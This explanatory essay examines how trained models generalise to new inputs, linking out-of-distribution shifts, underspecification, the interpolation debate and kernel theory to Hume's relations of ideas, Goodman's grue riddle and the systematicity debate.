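# How learned models generalise: resemblance, proportion, composition and cause, and the failures each predicts

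## What does it mean for a model to generalise by a relation?

Generalisation is what a trained model does with inputs that were not among its training examples. A spam filter, for example, has to sort messages written after its training ended. The old examples bear on a new message only through some relation between them. The message may resemble old spam overall, or it may contain a few words that often appeared in spam. Philosophers since David Hume have asked which relations lead the mind from one idea to another. Researchers can study this more easily in a model because they choose the examples. They can arrange for different relations to lead to different outputs, then check which output the model gives.

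*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three uses of the word "generalisation": the process of drawing something general from examples, the rule or concept that results, and the application of that result to new data. Failures on new inputs concern the third use.

### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, up to trillions of them according to the glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026). The function is a chain of simple layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Gradient descent finds the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. After training, the weights stay fixed.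 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts networks trained this way with ordinary software, which runs on hand-written instructions. No programmer wrote the network's rule, so no one can simply look it up.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has about 128,000 distinct tokens, each with an embedding of 8,192 numbers (Serret 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each position in the text draws on other positions through a step called attention. Attention compares a vector from the current token with a vector from each token in view, converts each comparison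 into a weight using a kernel (a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as a number), and takes the weighted average. This similarity is between tokens of one text. Whether the model's answers rest on similarity to its training examples is a separate, empirical question.

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in their input, with no change to the weights. This is called in-context learning, and because of it the "old cases" behind an answer can be in either the weights or the input.

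### Five ways for an input to be new

A model's training distribution is the source of its training examples, including how often each kind occurs. Most theory assumes that test examples come independently from the same source. Without that assumption, there are no mathematical guarantees in general, as Ilievski and colleagues point out. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution rarely or never produces inputs of its kind. The term covers at least five different situations, and a model may cope with one but fail in another.

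The mildest change is a new mix of familiar inputs. Suppose one in a hundred training photographs showed a dog in snow, and now one in ten photographs does. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a classical guarantee of learning theory still holds after such a change, given more training examples. The number needed grows with the largest ratio of new to old frequency, so if the snow photographs have the largest ratio, the model needs roughly ten times as many examples. The theorem gives no guarantee for inputs that never occurred in training, and they concede that most of the cases people care about are of this kind.

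A larger magnitude is a value beyond the range covered in training, such as a sentence longer than any in the training data. A new combination arranges familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, such as a known word in a new context. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites studies in which language models got substantially worse on both. A new entity is a word, person or instrument that was absent from training. A broken correlation arises when two features that occurred together in training no longer do. Conklin gives the example of image classifiers that have difficulty with horses standing on anything other than grass, because so many training photographs show horses in pastures. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors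 had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Grass and ink are shortcuts, features that predict the answer in training but not when the model is used.

How an input is new depends on the examples that came before it. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) shows this with a toy experiment in which green objects are "daxes", purple objects are "feps", and the test object is always a green circle.

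- If the learner has seen a green diamond (dax) and a purple circle (fep), colour and shape went together in training and the green circle breaks the correlation.
- If it has seen a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep), the circle is a shape it has never met.
- If it has seen all three of those objects, it knows green and it knows circles, and only the combination is new.

### Why the data do not fix the answer

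Aaronson and colleagues give a small example of how generalisation can fail in principle. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training image. The network could fit all of these images and still mislabel every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow, though nobody would expect it to. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs x. Another rule outputs x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules agree on every training image because y is always 0, but when the pixel is yellow, the XOR rule swaps the two labels.

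More data of the same kind would not help, because both rules would fit a million more photographs with a red corner equally well. The XOR rule is also not much harder for a network to represent. The puzzle descends from Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", a colour word that fits all past emeralds but not future ones.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the preference for one over another has to come from the learner. This preference is usually called inductive bias, and it comes from the network's design and the training method. Aaronson and colleagues, for example, favour a bias towards rules that depend on few features. Dasgupta and colleagues make the strong claim that the training data always underdetermine decisions on unseen data. Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorem states that, without prior knowledge, no learning method generalises better than any other when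 averaged over all possible distributions.

D'Amour and colleagues found that working models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data can differ much more on unfamiliar data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code, and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The scores of ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

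Pixelation lowered the ResNet copies' accuracy by about 56 points on average, while changing the seed typically moved it by only two or three. Most of the drop was common to all fifty copies, so it came from something they shared. An account of generalisation in terms of relations might explain this shared drop, but it can explain little of the variation between seeds.

Other researchers measure or exploit the fact that more than one rule can fit the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different out-of-distribution predictions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) searches for these different fits by training one network with several output heads, which must all fit the labelled training data but make different predictions on unlabelled test inputs.

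### A definition and a test

A model generalises by a relation when its answers on new inputs are the ones that relation to the training cases would give, even where rival relations would give different answers. The last condition matters most because a high score can't identify the relation when its rivals give the same answers. For example, if a red pixel always matches the label in a set of cat and dog images, every candidate rule scores perfectly. The definition covers only behaviour, so two networks could satisfy it through quite different internal mechanisms. One network could also follow different relations on different tasks.

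The test, then, is to build inputs on which the relations disagree, such as the green circle. A rule-based learner answers by a condition on a few features. Once the purple diamond and the purple circle have both turned out to be feps, shape is clearly irrelevant, and the green circle must be a dax. A resemblance-based (or exemplar-based) learner weighs all features at once. The green circle shares its colour with one dax and its shape with one fep, so the two labels tie, and the purple diamond can't break the tie because it shares neither feature with the green circle. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on the green circle after two kinds of training, one with no circles and one that includes a purple circle. Both sorts of learner should answer correctly after the first kind, so it serves as a check that the learner has picked up colour at all. A drop in accuracy from the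 first to the second indicates that the learner generalises by resemblance.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applies the same design to small transformers trained on synthetic data. The models generalised by the rule when the old cases were stored in their weights and by resemblance when the old cases were in the input, though suitable pretraining could overcome the tendency to use resemblance. A claim that a model generalises by resemblance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the old cases are in the weights or the input.

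Such tests can rule out only the relations they compare. A model whose answer matches one of them may still be generalising by another relation that nobody has considered.

### Five springs and a tag

Five identical springs stretch by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm under forces of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 newtons (N). Each has a tag printed with its force. The task is to give the force from the stretch and the tag. Copying the tag, doubling the stretch in centimetres, and looking up the matching spring all give the right force for these five springs.

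A sixth spring of the same make, stretched to 10 cm, has no tag. The nearest training case is the 5 cm spring, so resemblance gives 10 N. Proportion, at 2 N per centimetre, gives 20 N. The test shows which relation a model follows, but not whether that relation is true of springs. A real spring pulled to twice its tested range may have deformed, so both answers could be wrong.

Even the instruction to continue the trend doesn't determine a single formula. F = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) passes through all five training points for any c. With c = 0.001, it barely differs from proportion inside the training range, giving 7.001 N instead of 7 N at 3.5 cm, but outside that range, at 10 cm, it gives about 35 N instead of 20 N.

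The second test uses a spring stretched 3 cm, with its tag changed to read 10. A model that copies tags outputs 10 N, while a causal predictor outputs 6 N. In training, the force determined both the stretch and the tag. Here someone has set the tag from outside, which is called an intervention, so the tag no longer carries information about the force, but the stretch still does. A model that uses proportion also outputs 6 N, so this test cannot distinguish proportion from cause. A spring twice as stiff could, because at 3 cm it is under 12 N, and a model predicts this only if it counts stiffness among the causes of the stretch. It could not have learned to do so from the five training springs, because their stiffness did not vary.

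Resemblance makes no definite prediction until someone fixes the weight of each feature, as the altered tag shows. If 1 cm of stretch counts as much as 2 N on the tag, the closest training case in straight-line distance is the 4 cm spring with the tag reading 8, one step away on each feature. The prediction is then 8 N, which neither the tag nor the stretch alone would give. Ignoring the tag changes the prediction to 6 N, and weighting it heavily changes it to 10 N.

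### The trouble with "interpolation"

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is clear for the springs, since 3.5 cm lies between training cases and 10 cm lies beyond them. It becomes less clear with many features, so the rule that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly is a poor substitute for the fuller account above.

By the standard geometric definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates when it falls outside. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, such as a segment for two points or a triangle for three. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull. The paper cites a theorem for points drawn evenly from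 a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull goes to 1 if the number of training points is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about eleven trillion points. CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images.

Test images also fall outside the hull when it is computed from learned features, unless only a few features are used. With 10 features picked at random from a pretrained network, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the hull. With 20 features 21% did, and with 30 none did. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data demand extrapolation in this sense even when the distribution has not changed. If a classifier extrapolates on every ordinary test photograph and still gets most of them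 right, extrapolation in this sense does not distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether test points lie inside the hull of the training data depends on the space in which one measures. Points on a curved arc lie between its two ends when measured along the arc, but they do not lie on the straight line joining those ends. He compressed the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership, which was a poor guide. His networks were small image classifiers, and the result about closeness is weaker evidence for resemblance than it looks, because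 a model that followed some other relation might also make more mistakes on unusual images. The two sides may not disagree much about CIFAR-10, since *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images lie outside the hull of the raw pixels but not very far outside.

Confusingly, "interpolation regime" is a separate technical term, meaning that a model fits its training data with zero loss. It is safest to speak of extrapolation only along a named quantity, such as stretch beyond 5 cm or sentence length beyond 20 words. Each relation then predicts something definite beyond that range, and each has its own weaknesses.

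| Relation | What it holds fixed | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The answer of the most similar training cases | Inputs that look like the wrong cases; values far beyond the training range |
| Co-occurrence in text | How often, and in what order, words appeared together | Rare wordings of familiar facts; facts in reversed order |
| Proportion | The ratio or trend between quantities | Ranges where the trend bends or stops |
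| Sameness and analogy | The pattern of roles, whatever fills them | Cases where the particular filler matters |
| Combination of parts | What each part contributes, and the rule for joining them | Idioms and exceptions; parts that alter one another's effect |
| Cause | How each variable arises from its causes | Changes in the mechanism itself; a mistaken causal model |

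## Which relations between ideas have philosophers distinguished?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what determines which idea follows another in the mind, and one can ask roughly the same question about a trained model. He worked on this question in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), and drew up a short list of the relations that by themselves lead the mind from one idea to another, and a long list of every respect in which a person can compare two things. Most of the relations by which a model might generalise have some counterpart on these lists, although the match is often loose.

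### Three principles of association

In *Of the connexion or association of ideas*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume names three principles of association: resemblance, contiguity in time or place, and cause and effect. *Of the Association of Ideas*, from his later book, gives an example of each. A picture makes us think of the person or thing it depicts, talk of one apartment in a building leads to talk of the others, and the thought of a wound brings the thought of pain.

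Hume considered association only a "gentle force". It usually prevails, but the mind can also join ideas that nothing connects. He thought cause and effect made the strongest connection. Two ideas can also be associated through a third, and the connection weakens with each extra link, as fourth cousins are less closely connected than brothers.

Hume admitted that he could not easily prove his list complete. He thought all anyone can do is go through many instances and look for what connects the ideas in each. He suggested that contrast, an awkward case, might be a mixture of causation and resemblance, because one of two contraries destroys the other.

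### Seven ways to compare two things

In *Of relations*, Hume distinguishes two senses of the word "relation". In everyday talk, two things are related if one brings the other to mind. Philosophers also use the word for any respect in which we can compare two things, even if neither brings the other to mind. Distance is a relation in the philosophers' sense, even though people say that two very distant things have no relation.

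Hume sorted relations between ideas into seven kinds. In *Of knowledge*, he then divided the seven by whether a relation could change while the ideas of the two things stayed the same.

| Relation | Can it change while the ideas stay the same? | Example | Also a principle of association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | No | Two eggs look alike | Yes |
| Contrariety | No | Existence and non-existence | No |
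| Degree of a quality | No | One shade of blue is darker than another | No |
| Proportion in quantity or number | No | Three times five is half of thirty | No |
| Identity | Yes | Whether this egg is the one that was here yesterday | No |
| Time and place | Yes | Two chairs stand a metre apart | Yes, as contiguity |
| Causation | Yes | Water suffocates a person who breathes it | Yes |

Some relations can change while the objects themselves stay the same. Distance is one, since moving a chair changes how far it is from another chair without changing either chair. Identity belongs in the same group because two objects could be perfectly alike, and even appear in the same place at different times, and still be two objects. Causation belongs there because inspecting an object never reveals what it will do. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume argues that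 even Adam, on his first day and with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him.

Resemblance has a special position on the long list because, according to Hume, we can't compare two things unless they resemble each other to some degree. He added that when a great many things share a quality, their resemblance doesn't bring any one of them to mind, because there are too many to choose from.

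### What experience can overturn

The relations that depend only on ideas can give certainty. For example, no observation could show that three times five is not half of thirty. But we can conceive of the opposite of any matter of fact, even that the sun will not rise tomorrow, so experience could in principle overturn any belief about matters of fact.

Hume changed his mind about whether geometry is as exact as arithmetic and algebra. In the *Treatise*, he held that only arithmetic and algebra stay exact through long chains of reasoning, because they have a precise standard for when two numbers are equal, namely that each unit in one has a partner in the other. He thought geometry less exact because its first principles come from how lines and figures look. In the *Enquiry*, he grouped geometry with arithmetic and algebra without this reservation.

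A model that generalises by proportion is not necessarily more reliable than one that generalises by cause. It is certain that 10 is twice 5, but a real spring may not pull twice as hard when stretched 10 cm as when stretched 5 cm. Hume makes the same point about the law that a moving body's force is proportional to its mass times its velocity. Geometry helps people apply the law to machines, but only experience could have revealed it.

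Two things that resemble each other in some ways may still differ in others. Hume remarks that eggs look very much alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Something could fall from the clouds that resembled snow in every other way but tasted of salt. So any generalisation involves both a relation between the old case and the new one and an assumption that the answer follows that relation. This assumption is never certain, even if the relation is.

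Hume argued that neither pure reasoning nor past experience can justify the assumption that the future will be like the past. Pure reasoning can't justify it because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change, and any argument from past experience already relies on the assumption. He explained the assumption by custom, meaning that after enough similar cases, the mind comes to expect the usual result.

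### The missing shade of blue

Hume held as a general rule that every simple idea copies an earlier sensation. We can't form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple, for example, without having tasted one. But in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, he describes an exception. A man has seen colours of every kind except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other shades of blue in order from the deepest to the lightest. The man will notice a gap where the neighbouring shades differ more than elsewhere. Hume believed that the man could also imagine the missing shade, but thought the case too unusual to justify giving up the rule.

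This is a small case of generalising by resemblance, since the familiar shades on either side determine the new one. Copying the most similar known shade would not be enough. If the neighbours have a lightness of 40 and 60, copying gives one of those two shades, while averaging them gives 50, the missing one. The man also needs to notice the order of the shades, which is a matter of degree in a quality as well as overall likeness.

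Hume did not ask whether the man could imagine a blue lighter than any in the row. No weighted average of the known shades could produce one if the weights are positive and add up to one. The man would have to continue the series, which relies on something closer to proportion. The taste of pineapple is even harder to imagine, because it has no row of neighbouring tastes.

### Goodman's "grue"

If custom explains why we expect the future to be like the past, we can still ask which regularities we form customs about. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that Hume had missed this question, which Goodman called the new riddle of induction.

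The argument uses an invented word, "grue", and a fixed date, say the first day of 2030. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Nothing has to change colour to be grue.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All these examinations took place before 2030, so every one of these emeralds is also grue.
3. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
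4. Consider an emerald that nobody examines until 2031. If all emeralds are green, it is green. If all emeralds are grue, it is blue.

A different invented word would yield a different prediction, so the observations alone support any prediction about the next emerald. To say that they support "green", we need a further reason to prefer that word.

Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as defective because its definition mentions a date, since a definition of "green" can mention one too. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen".

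This symmetry is exact. Considering only green and blue things, let g be 0 for green and 1 for blue, and let y be 0 for things examined before the date and 1 for the rest. Let u be 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Then u = g XOR y, and g = u XOR y. The red-pixel example has the same structure, with the corner pixel in place of the date. Green is simple and grue is complicated for a learner that starts with g and y, and the reverse is true for one that starts with u and y. A preference for simple rules, such as Aaronson and colleagues' preference for rules that depend on few features, therefore needs a starting list of features.

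Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. He held that "green" is the right word to project because people have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Many readers find this unsatisfying, since it seems to make sound prediction depend on the history of a language. It does at least attribute the preference for "green" to the learner's past rather than to the emeralds.

### Alike in what respect?

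Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that similarity cannot settle the matter, even though green emeralds seem more alike than a mixture of green and blue ones. He argued that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until one adds in what respect. Whatever happens next will resemble the past in some respect, so "the future will be like the past" rules nothing out.

He also argued that counting shared properties can't measure similarity. If belonging to any set of objects counts as a property, then with n objects there are 2^n such properties, and any two objects share exactly 2^(n−2) of them. Every pair is therefore equally similar by this count, whatever the objects are. In a world of two eggs and a hammer, the eggs share two properties, being one of the eggs and being one of the three objects. Each egg also shares two properties with the hammer.

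Getting a different result requires weighting some properties more heavily than others, and Goodman thought the weights vary with purpose and circumstances. He described three glasses, two containing colourless liquid and one containing red. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye. A thirsty person would do better to group the red glass with the plain water.

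The spring with the altered tag is another example, because its closest match changed with the weight given to the tag. But Goodman's argument does not show that resemblance is useless for prediction. If someone fixes the weight of each feature in advance, the hypothesis that a model answers by resemblance can fail a test.

### Quine on natural kinds

W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, had already offered an answer to grue in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He agreed that logic alone can't define similarity, but he thought no creature could learn anything without some inborn sense of which things are more alike than others. A child learning the word "yellow" from examples has to treat some new objects as closer to those examples than others. Teaching can't create this sense from nothing, because all teaching by example depends on it. We project "green" because, by our own sense of similarity,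 two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one.

Quine appealed to natural selection to explain why an inborn sense of similarity would match the world. Animals whose inborn groupings led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing. He claimed that if induction works, biology can help explain why. He did not offer this as a proof that induction works, since the evidence for natural selection itself rests on induction.

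Quine thought that the sciences replace our inborn standard of similarity with better ones. Colour is useful for finding food but matters little in physics. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because of their shared ancestry. Quine also thought that a mature science can drop the general notion of similarity altogether. Chemists, for instance, can compare the composition of molecules directly.

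An answer like this would have to differ for an artificial network, which has no evolutionary past and gets its inductive bias from choices that people made. Nothing guarantees that this bias will match the features that matter in use. Quine's account also suggests that similarity may change during learning, so it is risky to measure the similarity of raw inputs and assume that a trained network uses the same measure.

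### "John loves Mary"

Besides the riddle of grue, which concerns what features matter, another objection to association is that it doesn't capture structure. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three ideas, so merely associating John, loving and Mary doesn't settle who loves whom.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built on this in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They observed that human thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

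Their explanation was that thought works like a language. The mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, each of which contributes the same meaning wherever it occurs, and rules for combining symbols into larger wholes. A mind with the resources for one of the two thoughts automatically has the resources for the other. Clatterbuck (2023), in *Hume’s Externalist Gambit*, sets out the case against association as an argument in three steps:

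- Systematically related sentences are built from the same parts, and each part must mean approximately the same thing in each sentence.
- In an associative system, the representation of a thing depends on context and is spread over many elements.
- So a part will not make the same contribution in each sentence, and the system will not be systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that handled both sentences. They objected that someone could just as easily build a network that handled only one, so the associative design does not explain why the two abilities always go together in people. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this as a dilemma in which a neural network either fails to be systematic or succeeds only by implementing a system of symbols and rules.

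### Replies on behalf of association

Clatterbuck argues that Hume foresaw this kind of objection. On this reading, Hume denied that human thought is always as orderly as his opponents supposed, and pointed out that associative systems are more orderly than they recognised. He held that any remaining order came from outside the mind, through experience with ordinary language.

Hume denied that anyone has an idea of a triangle in general. In his view, we picture a particular triangle, and the word "triangle" connects it to memories of others that we are ready to recall. If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and claims that all triangles have equal angles, the word soon brings to mind triangles that don't, and the person sees the mistake. Clatterbuck also cites a 2007 study by Lupyan and colleagues in which people learned abstract classes better when the examples had names.

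The hub can explain how "Mary" might contribute the same thing to different sentences, which answers the middle part of the argument. It doesn't yet explain how a learner tells who loves whom. An associationist can point out that English marks the difference by word order, so a learner that picks up regularities in word order gets the structure from the language. A defender of symbols will reply that noticing these regularities already requires the ability to track roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that animals without language think systematically, and if they are right, language can't be the only source of this structure. This objection has less force for a language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text.

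Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, makes the more limited argument that one kind of learning, the gradual reduction of error against a target, underlies most of the successes of recent AI, from language models to game-playing programs. The targets need not come from a human teacher. Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed this sort of learning as statistical modelling that could never acquire systematic rules. Rothschild thinks these successes show that it is far more powerful than they allowed, though he grants that how systematic the resulting systems are is still debatable.

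His associationism is modest because it covers only how a system learns. He acknowledges that the networks that succeeded have far more elaborate designs than anything the classical associationists imagined. If a transformer handles "Mary loves John" correctly, its architecture may be partly responsible, and the success would not show that Hume's three principles explain what the trained system does.

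The dilemma is unresolved. Millière and Buckner report mixed results from tests on new combinations, along with evidence that some networks develop internal mechanisms for tying items to roles. Philosophers disagree about whether such mechanisms amount to symbols and rules. This disagreement may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, since a network that reliably implements a rule will give the rule's answers either way.

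### What Hume's lists leave out

Hume was classifying relations in thought, which may not match the outputs a system gives for its inputs. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) examines this mismatch for causal judgement. On Wu's reading, Hume thought causal judgement required more than expectations that change with the evidence. The learner must also get its idea of causal necessity from experience, be able to compare cases in the relevant respect, and believe the result rather than merely suppose it. The idea of necessity comes from feeling the mind drawn from one event to the event that usually accompanies it.

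A model trained only on text gets its evidence about outside events through reports. Reports may mention an event more or less often than it happens, so the model could predict text well and still misjudge the world. Wu leaves open whether anything in the model counts as a felt pull. The argument therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't establish that language models have what Hume required, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

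In one of Wu's examples, two systems must each learn a hidden bit θ and then answer x XOR θ for a new bit x. Both learn θ from one example and correctly report the probability that θ is 1. The first system uses θ when it answers, while the second always answers x. When θ is 1, the second system gets every input wrong, even though its probability reports match the first system's. Asking a model whether it knows a relation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether its answers follow that relation.

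Hume's categories also fit trained models imperfectly. Contiguity in time or place is only a rough precursor of co-occurrence in text, where words can appear together even if the things they name never do. His "identity" means the persistence of one object through time, which differs from recognising the same pattern in unfamiliar objects.

Composition is missing from both lists, although Hume says that the imagination is free to separate ideas and rejoin them in any form, as in winged horses and fiery dragons. Clatterbuck says that Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded this freedom as a significant departure from pure associationism. But to work out whether a winged horse can fly, a learner needs a rule for inferring properties of the whole from its parts, and Hume's account of the imagination doesn't provide one.

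## Do trained networks answer by resemblance to their training examples?

A kernel resolves Goodman's objection to loose talk of similarity because it gives every pair of inputs a definite similarity score. The claim that a network answers by resemblance can then be written as an equation that an experiment can contradict.

### Predicting with a kernel

A kernel predictor answers a new input x with a sum over its training cases:

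f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new input x and xᵢ, and aᵢ is the weight given to xᵢ. In the simplest version, a similarity vote, aᵢ is the label of xᵢ, either +1 or −1, and the sign of the sum is the answer. In kernel regression, training sets the weights so that the formula at least approximately reproduces the training labels.

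Most people who use kernels choose one that falls with distance. Shepard's law, which the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, describes a similar curve for generalisation in humans and other animals. The probability that a response learned for one stimulus carries over to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Researchers estimate this distance from how often subjects treat one stimulus like the other. Shepard derived the curve by supposing that a property such as being edible covers a region of stimuli whose size and position the learner doesn't know. A close neighbour of an edible berry is more likely to lie in the same region than a distant one.

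A predictor can use this formula without relying on resemblance in the ordinary sense. For the five springs, suppose the similarity of two springs is the product of their stretches. Kernel regression then yields f(x) = 2x and predicts 20 N for the spring stretched to 10 cm, the same answer as a proportional rule. With a kernel that falls steeply with distance, the same method predicts almost 0 N, because the new spring has almost no similarity to any training example. Dividing the vote by the total similarity would instead give about 10 N, the force of the nearest spring. The hypothesis to test is therefore that networks use a kernel that falls with distance, for a specified measure of distance.

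A kernel of this sort predicts two kinds of failure. If one training case is much closer to the new input than the rest, the network will tend to copy its answer, even when the small remaining difference matters. If the closest cases all have the opposite of the correct answer, the network will be confidently wrong, because the cases with the most weight all support the same answer. For example, inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning.

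### When a network is a kernel predictor

Gradient descent gives a reason to expect this behaviour from some networks. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output on input x with respect to its weights, which lists how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. If the loss is squared error, one small training step works as follows.

1. Each training case i pushes the weights in the direction g(xᵢ), with a force proportional to the network's current error on that case, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), where yᵢ is the wanted output.
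2. This push also changes the output on a new input x, and the change is large if g(x) and g(xᵢ) point in similar directions. The dot product g(x)·g(xᵢ), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures this.
3. The total change in f(x) is therefore approximately η times the sum over all training cases of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) × g(x)·g(xᵢ), where η is proportional to the step size.

This has the form of a kernel predictor, with the errors as weights and the dot product as the similarity. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the dot product the neural tangent kernel in 2018. They proved that it stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, provided the network's weights are scaled in a particular way. Each of the network's weights then moves so little that the gradients hardly change. Adding up all the steps gives a kernel predictor with one fixed kernel, plus the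 untrained network's output.

Practical networks have finite width, and their gradients often change a great deal during training, which researchers call feature learning. A network's design and starting weights determine a fixed kernel before any labels are used, whereas in feature learning the labels help determine which inputs count as similar. Two photographs that start far apart may end up close because they share a label. One can still add up the training steps, but no single similarity measure chosen in advance covers all of them. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether a particular trained network generalises by resemblance.

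### Telling similarity from rules

Learned features also raise an older problem. Hahn and Chater (1998) show in *Similarity and rules* how easily similarity-based and rule-based accounts can mimic each other. Given any rule, we can define two inputs as similar if the rule gives them the same output and dissimilar if it doesn't. A learner that goes by this similarity will always give the rule's answers. Conversely, a procedure for computing similarity is itself a kind of rule.

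They solve this by asking how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" leaves out most of an animal's features, and an animal either meets its condition or doesn't. Judging by similarity means comparing the new animal with a remembered one in equal detail, and the match can be partial. The other two combinations of level of detail and type of match are also possible.

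| | The match must be complete | A partial match is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stored item leaves out details | Rule | Prototype, a list of typical features |
| Stored item is a full instance | Memory bank, which recognises only exact repeats | Similarity |

Hahn and Chater also distinguish following a rule from merely behaving as a rule describes. Newton's laws describe the planets' orbits, but no representation of those laws guides the planets' motion. A behavioural test on a network can show at most that the network behaves as a rule describes.

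### The partial-exposure test

The earlier green-circle test, which psychologists would call a test of partial exposure, avoids the mimicry problem because it fixes the features in advance. Dasgupta and colleagues first tried it on models whose behaviour they could predict. A linear classifier did equally well on the held-out combination whether or not its training data included the irrelevant feature. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of kernel regression, did much worse after partial exposure, and narrowing its kernel increased the drop. Small neural networks fell between the two, and wider ones behaved more like the Gaussian process. Tangent-kernel theory might suggest this trend, although these networks had very few units and Dasgupta and colleagues leave a kernel explanation to future work.

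They then trained a text network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of test reviews containing it. When the word appeared in training reviews of only one sentiment, accuracy on reviews of the other sentiment that contained it fell to 30%. Resemblance alone would produce a tie between the two labels and accuracy of about 50%, so it can't be the whole explanation. The network also learned to detect "film" more easily than sentiment, and when the two cues had occurred together in training, it mostly classified reviews by the word.

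Photographs of faces gave clearer evidence, since accuracy dropped even for pairs of features that were about equally easy to learn. For a learner that weighs all features, extra examples can make a new combination harder to classify. Networks trained to recognise men classified 60% of blond men correctly when the training set included blond women but no blond men, and 75% when it included neither.

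These results contrast with those in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, where Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers generalised by rule from cases stored in their weights. The two papers used different architectures and different inputs. Chan and colleagues gave each stimulus two clean, separate features of equal standing. Neither paper establishes which difference matters.

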